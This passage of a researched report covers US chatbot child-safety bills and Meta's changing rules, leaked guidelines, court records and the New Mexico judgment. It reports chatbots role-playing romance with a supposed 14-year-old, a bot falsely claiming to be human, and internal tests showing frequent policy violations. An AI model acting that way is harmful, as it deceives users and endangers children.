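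Meta AI is a harder case because it is a general assistant. In ParentsTogether Action's test, it acted out a romantic evening with a supposed 14-year-old. A court would have to decide whether one conversation amounts to "persistent" affection. Meta could avoid the question by making the assistant less affectionate towards everyone or by barring minors from using it.

Some of the bill's duties would protect adults too. Companies would have to program every chatbot not to claim to be human when a user asks. "Big sis Billie" claimed to be human when Thongbue Wongbandue asked whether it was real. Chatbots could not pose as doctors or other licensed professionals, and they would have to tell users regularly that they do not provide medical services. However, the bill would not require medical statements to be true, so a chatbot that gave this notice could still recommend crystals for cancer.

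The US attorney general could seek civil penalties for breaches of the ban, the age checks and the disclosure rules, while state attorneys general could ask a court to stop such breaches. The bill would not give families a right to sue. At the September hearing, Hawley had said that companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury" and pointed to other legislation of his that would let victims go to court. The GUARD Act does not mention Section 230, which would remain available as a defence in private lawsuits. Section 230 would not block the two new offences, because it does not restrict federal criminal prosecutions.

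### Objections to the bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed both versions of the bill. Its first complaint was that the bill overrides parents. EFF noted that the original text blocks minors without allowing parental consent or an appeal when the age check is wrong, and the revised text adds neither. A parent could not let a 17-year-old use a storytelling character, even if the parent thought it was harmless.

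EFF also argued that cautious companies would block teenagers from far more than companion chatbots. It gave the example of a teenager who contacts a customer-service chatbot about a problem with an order, and predicted that many companies would restrict access rather than build an age check. This objection was stronger against Hawley's original bill, which required age checks for all chatbots except those that cannot answer on topics outside a narrow purpose. A shop that builds its chatbot on a general model might not qualify for that exemption. Under the revised bill, the shop would need to check ages only if its chatbot behaved like a companion.

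The revision did least to address the privacy objection. Adults would have to prove their age to use an AI companion, and EFF pointed out that the listed methods, such as bank records or a verified app-store account, are still tied to a person's real identity. Millions of Americans lack current identification or a suitable account, and others would stay away rather than hand over their data. The bill allows any other "commercially reasonable method", which could include less intrusive checks. It also limits how much data companies may collect and bars them from selling it. But users would still have to trust those safeguards when discussing something private with a chatbot.

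The technology industry's case is partly about effectiveness. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that many chatbot bills copy measures that had already failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warned that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. The GUARD Act would not prevent that patchwork, because it leaves in force any state law that protects users at least as well.

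The Washington Times (2025) expected privacy advocates and companies to argue that the First Amendment protects these services as speech. Blumenthal replied to the industry that "Big Tech knows what it's doing" and could see the harm for itself. The bill's findings address the argument more specifically, calling the protection of children from companions "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when they test whether a restriction on speech can stand. Hawley's substitute also narrowed the age checks and added a clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. These changes make the bill easier to defend, but a court could still find that a complete ban for 17-year-olds goes further than necessary.

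### Rival bills and the position in December 2026

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026 with 19 cosponsors, according to the reported version of the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill then had to compete with others for floor time.

On 5 August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four children's safety bills, two of them directly about chatbots. Schatz, who led the letter of 19 August 2025, wrote the CHATBOT Act with the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. It would require "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Parents would therefore make a decision that the law would make for them under the GUARD Act. Markey wrote the Youth AI Privacy Act, which addresses the complaints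 in his letters to Meta. It would limit manipulative design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of their data for training. The committee removed individuals' right to sue from the bill, as EPIC noted in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

In July, Senators Kim and Husted introduced the proposal that most directly addresses the passage Reuters exposed. Their bill would prohibit chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Such a rule could leave teenagers free to use chatbots for other things, but companies would still need to know which users are children.

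Meanwhile, the two chambers were deadlocked over social media. The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June. The Senate's KOSA would place a legal duty on platforms to prevent certain harms to minors, and the House bill does not go that far. Members of both chambers called the issue a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Blumenthal tried to pass KOSA by unanimous consent shortly before the autumn recess, but the Republican Rand Paul objected. Lawmakers still hoped to negotiate a compromise after the November elections.

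By December 2026, the full Senate had not voted on the GUARD Act. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

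## Meta's later rule changes and the court records, August 2025 to December 2026

While Congress debated, Meta kept changing how its chatbots could interact with teens. It announced most of the changes itself, but the new rules for its graders became public only through another leak. In January 2026, a lawsuit by New Mexico made public internal messages from early 2024, when Meta's staff were arguing over romantic chatbots and minors. These messages can be used to test Meta's claim that the passages on children were an error.

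### The first limits for teens

In mid-August 2025, Stone said that Meta no longer allowed its bots to have flirtatious or romantic conversations with children, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*. On 29 August, he announced that the company was training its systems to avoid flirty conversations with minors (Reuters, 2025). The statements are compatible, since Meta still had to retrain its models after changing the rules.

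The new limits also covered self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, and the chatbots were to direct teens who raised these subjects to professional help. Meta blocked minors from using some characters, including "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", but let them use characters focused on education and creativity, according to The Decoder (2025).

Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokesperson, called these "interim changes". She acknowledged that the chatbots had been able to discuss all these topics with teens, including romance, in ways that Meta had deemed appropriate, and said this was a mistake (TechCrunch's *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*). That is hard to reconcile with Stone's account that somebody had wrongly added notes to the document. If Meta had deemed some romantic conversations with teens appropriate, the policy itself was the mistake. However, TechCrunch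 paraphrased Otway, so little can be inferred from the exact wording.

### The replacement guidelines

In September, Business Insider obtained updated guidelines for the contractors who help train Meta's chatbots. TechBriefly (2025) summarised the main rules, and the table compares them with the Standards.

| Subject | The Standards | Replacement guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic role play with a minor | Acceptable without descriptions of sexual actions | Prohibited |
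| Romantic role play in which the user asks the chatbot to play a minor | No rule reported | Prohibited |
| Advice about intimacy for a minor | No rule reported | Prohibited |
| Describing a child as attractive | Acceptable | No specific rule reported |
| Age line at 13 | Applied to describing a child as sexually desirable | None reported; the bans refer to minors |

Meta reversed its position on romance. The Standards required graders to judge how explicit a reply to a child was. Under the replacement, they only need to know that the user is a minor to fail a love scene, whether gentle or graphic. The bans on romance and intimacy also give a 15-year-old the same protection as a 12-year-old.

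The new guidelines are less clear about describing children. Meta had removed the passage that allowed a chatbot to praise a child's body, but that alone did not prohibit such praise. The guidelines bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. One grader could reasonably decide that this ban covers a compliment to an eight-year-old, but another might not, since the compliment does not mention abuse. The old rules included sample answers that allowed such compliments, and the new ones would need sample answers that clearly prohibit them.

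These guidelines, as reported, show no sign of a change to the rule on false medical statements, which Meta had left unrevised in August, and Meta's announcements about teens did not address that rule. Because the replacement text came from a leak rather than from Meta, outsiders could not check what had happened to the rest of the Standards.

### Parental controls and the pause on AI characters

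On 17 October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teen's one-on-one chats with AI characters, or block particular characters. Parents would also see the topics their teen discussed with the characters and with Meta AI, but would not be able to turn off Meta AI itself. Mosseri, who heads Instagram, and Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, promised the first of these controls for early 2026 (*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025).

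That same week, Meta had begun to model its chatbots' answers to teens on film ratings for ages 13 and over. Those ratings are little help with romance, because a 13-year-old watching a love story doesn't take part in it. Mosseri and Wang addressed romance separately, writing that teens could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, "not romance". In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta added a note that the association neither rated nor endorsed its content settings.

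On 23 January 2026, before the parental controls arrived, Meta said that it would suspend teens' access to all existing AI characters worldwide within weeks while it built a new version. The suspension covers anyone who has given a teen's birth date and anyone Meta's software identifies as a likely teen, even if they registered as an adult. This addresses a weakness of the earlier age check, but its effectiveness depends on the software's accuracy. The new characters would come with parental controls.

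Meta called the pause on teens' access temporary but gave no end date. As of 12 July 2026, it had not updated its post to say that teens had regained access. That month it introduced alerts for parents, and in October it added controls in the Meta AI app.

The pause does not apply to Meta AI, which teens can still use with what Meta calls age-appropriate protections. But Meta AI produced the John Cena scene and the date in ParentsTogether Action's test. Teens who use it depend on Meta's training and filters.

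### The messages from early 2024

In August 2025, a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general wrote to AI industry leaders about child safety. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and demanded information from seven companies, including Meta, about harm to children and teens. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given at the Senate hearing on 16 September, cited both actions and argued that voluntary industry commitments would not solve the problem. The most detailed records of Meta's internal debate came from a state court.

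New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 over the risks that Facebook and Instagram posed to children. Chatbots entered the case late, and Meta argued that they were irrelevant and that producing the records four months before trial was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025.

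The state's filing became public on 26 January 2026, three days after Meta announced the pause. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quoted several staff messages. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18 did not seem "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

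Sinha and Davis objected to adults' use of underage characters, while the passage in the Standards that caused the outcry was about children's own conversations with a chatbot. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, came closer to that subject in an email, where he worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" that.

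The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, since the documents cited in the filing include nothing that he wrote:

- In a February 2024 message, an employee relayed his view that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with "at least younger teens", and that adults should not use underage characters for romance.
- A summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to stress choice and "non-censorship", and to allow adults racier conversations.
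- In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One said that staff had pushed for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

The March message is indirect evidence, because an employee was reporting what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* attributed the claim to the filing, but its headline states the claim more firmly than the message supports. The meeting summary may be more reliable, if someone wrote it as a record of the discussion. It agrees with what unnamed employees had told Horwitz about Zuckerberg's impatience with restrictions.

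Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not create underage ones for romance. Stone was right about the February message, in which Zuckerberg agreed with Sinha and Davis on underage characters. The state chose which documents to file, and a fuller record might reflect better on Zuckerberg.

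But Stone's reply was about explicit conversations, just as his defence of the rules in August had been about "sexualized" ones. In the March exchange, the employees also wrote that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. The Standards contained the same compromise, blocking explicit talk while allowing romance.

The March exchange is the strongest evidence in the filing against Meta's claim of error. A company building romantic chatbots for minors would need to tell its graders that romantic replies to minors were acceptable, so the sentence in the Standards looks like a product decision put into writing. But none of the messages Reuters described concerns the drafting of the Standards, and none shows who wrote the passages on children or whether Zuckerberg, Sinha or Davis ever read them. The example of the eight-year-old may still have been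 one writer's mistake, because nothing in these messages suggests that Meta planned romantic chatbots for children below its minimum age.

Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, 19 months after employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls. Staff had wanted parents to be able to turn off generative AI entirely, but the October controls applied only to the AI characters.

### Meta's own tests

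Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and an expert witness in the lawsuit, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. "Up to" suggests that this was the worst of several results. Meta had not released the product, according to the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), but the university's one-sentence notice omits this.

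Testers often choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so the 67% does not measure how often real teenagers' conversations went wrong. The figure is also hard to interpret because the university's notice doesn't include the number of prompts or the version of the rules that the testers applied. If they used the version of the Standards that Reuters saw, a romantic reply to a child would have counted as a pass.

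In a single round of testing in August 2025, Meta's contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts to rivals' chatbots from fake accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by WIRED. The prompts concerned self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and many were written as if by children in crisis. Meta defended this as responsible, industry-standard testing. Testing Meta's own chatbots the same way before and after the new limits would show how much the limits had achieved.

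### The New Mexico judgment

In the first phase of the trial, in March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people.

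Chatbots were a small part of the case. Jurors based the number of violations on how many under-18s in New Mexico had used the platforms without proper information about their risks, so it is impossible to attribute a share of the penalty to chatbots. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the claims and verdicts, does not mention chatbots.

Biedscheid addressed the chatbots in four of the judgment's 201 paragraphs. He cited testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, on how adults and adolescents can misuse them to create sexualised interactions. He did not cite McCoy's figure. He also found Meta's position inconsistent, because the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often adolescents get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid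 considered such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". His reasoning also undermines Meta's April 2025 response to the Journal, which dismissed the reporters' test conversations as hypothetical.

The order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor, which covers the use that Sinha and Davis had opposed in January 2024. The replacement guidelines already prohibited much of this, but to prevent it, Meta would probably also need filters or a block on some features.

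The order has several gaps. Biedscheid exempted WhatsApp because it does not recommend people or content to adolescents. That reason has little to do with chatbots, and Meta AI is available on WhatsApp too. He refused to appoint an outside monitor, so the state would have to rely largely on compliance reports that Meta must file with the court twice a year. He also concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children to check their ages. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as a minor until they prove otherwise.

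The judgment also leaves open whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words. Biedscheid held that the law did not block the state's claim because the claim concerned the design of Meta's platforms rather than what users posted. He declined to restrict features such as infinite scroll, partly because doing so might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He did not discuss either in the passage on chatbots, though that part of the order directly limits what a chatbot may write.

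Hendrix (2026) reported in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* that Meta said it would appeal, as it had after the jury's verdict. The restrictions are to last five years, but time during any appeal does not count toward that term if Meta posts a bond. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) noted in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the company had no deadline for introducing the safeguards.
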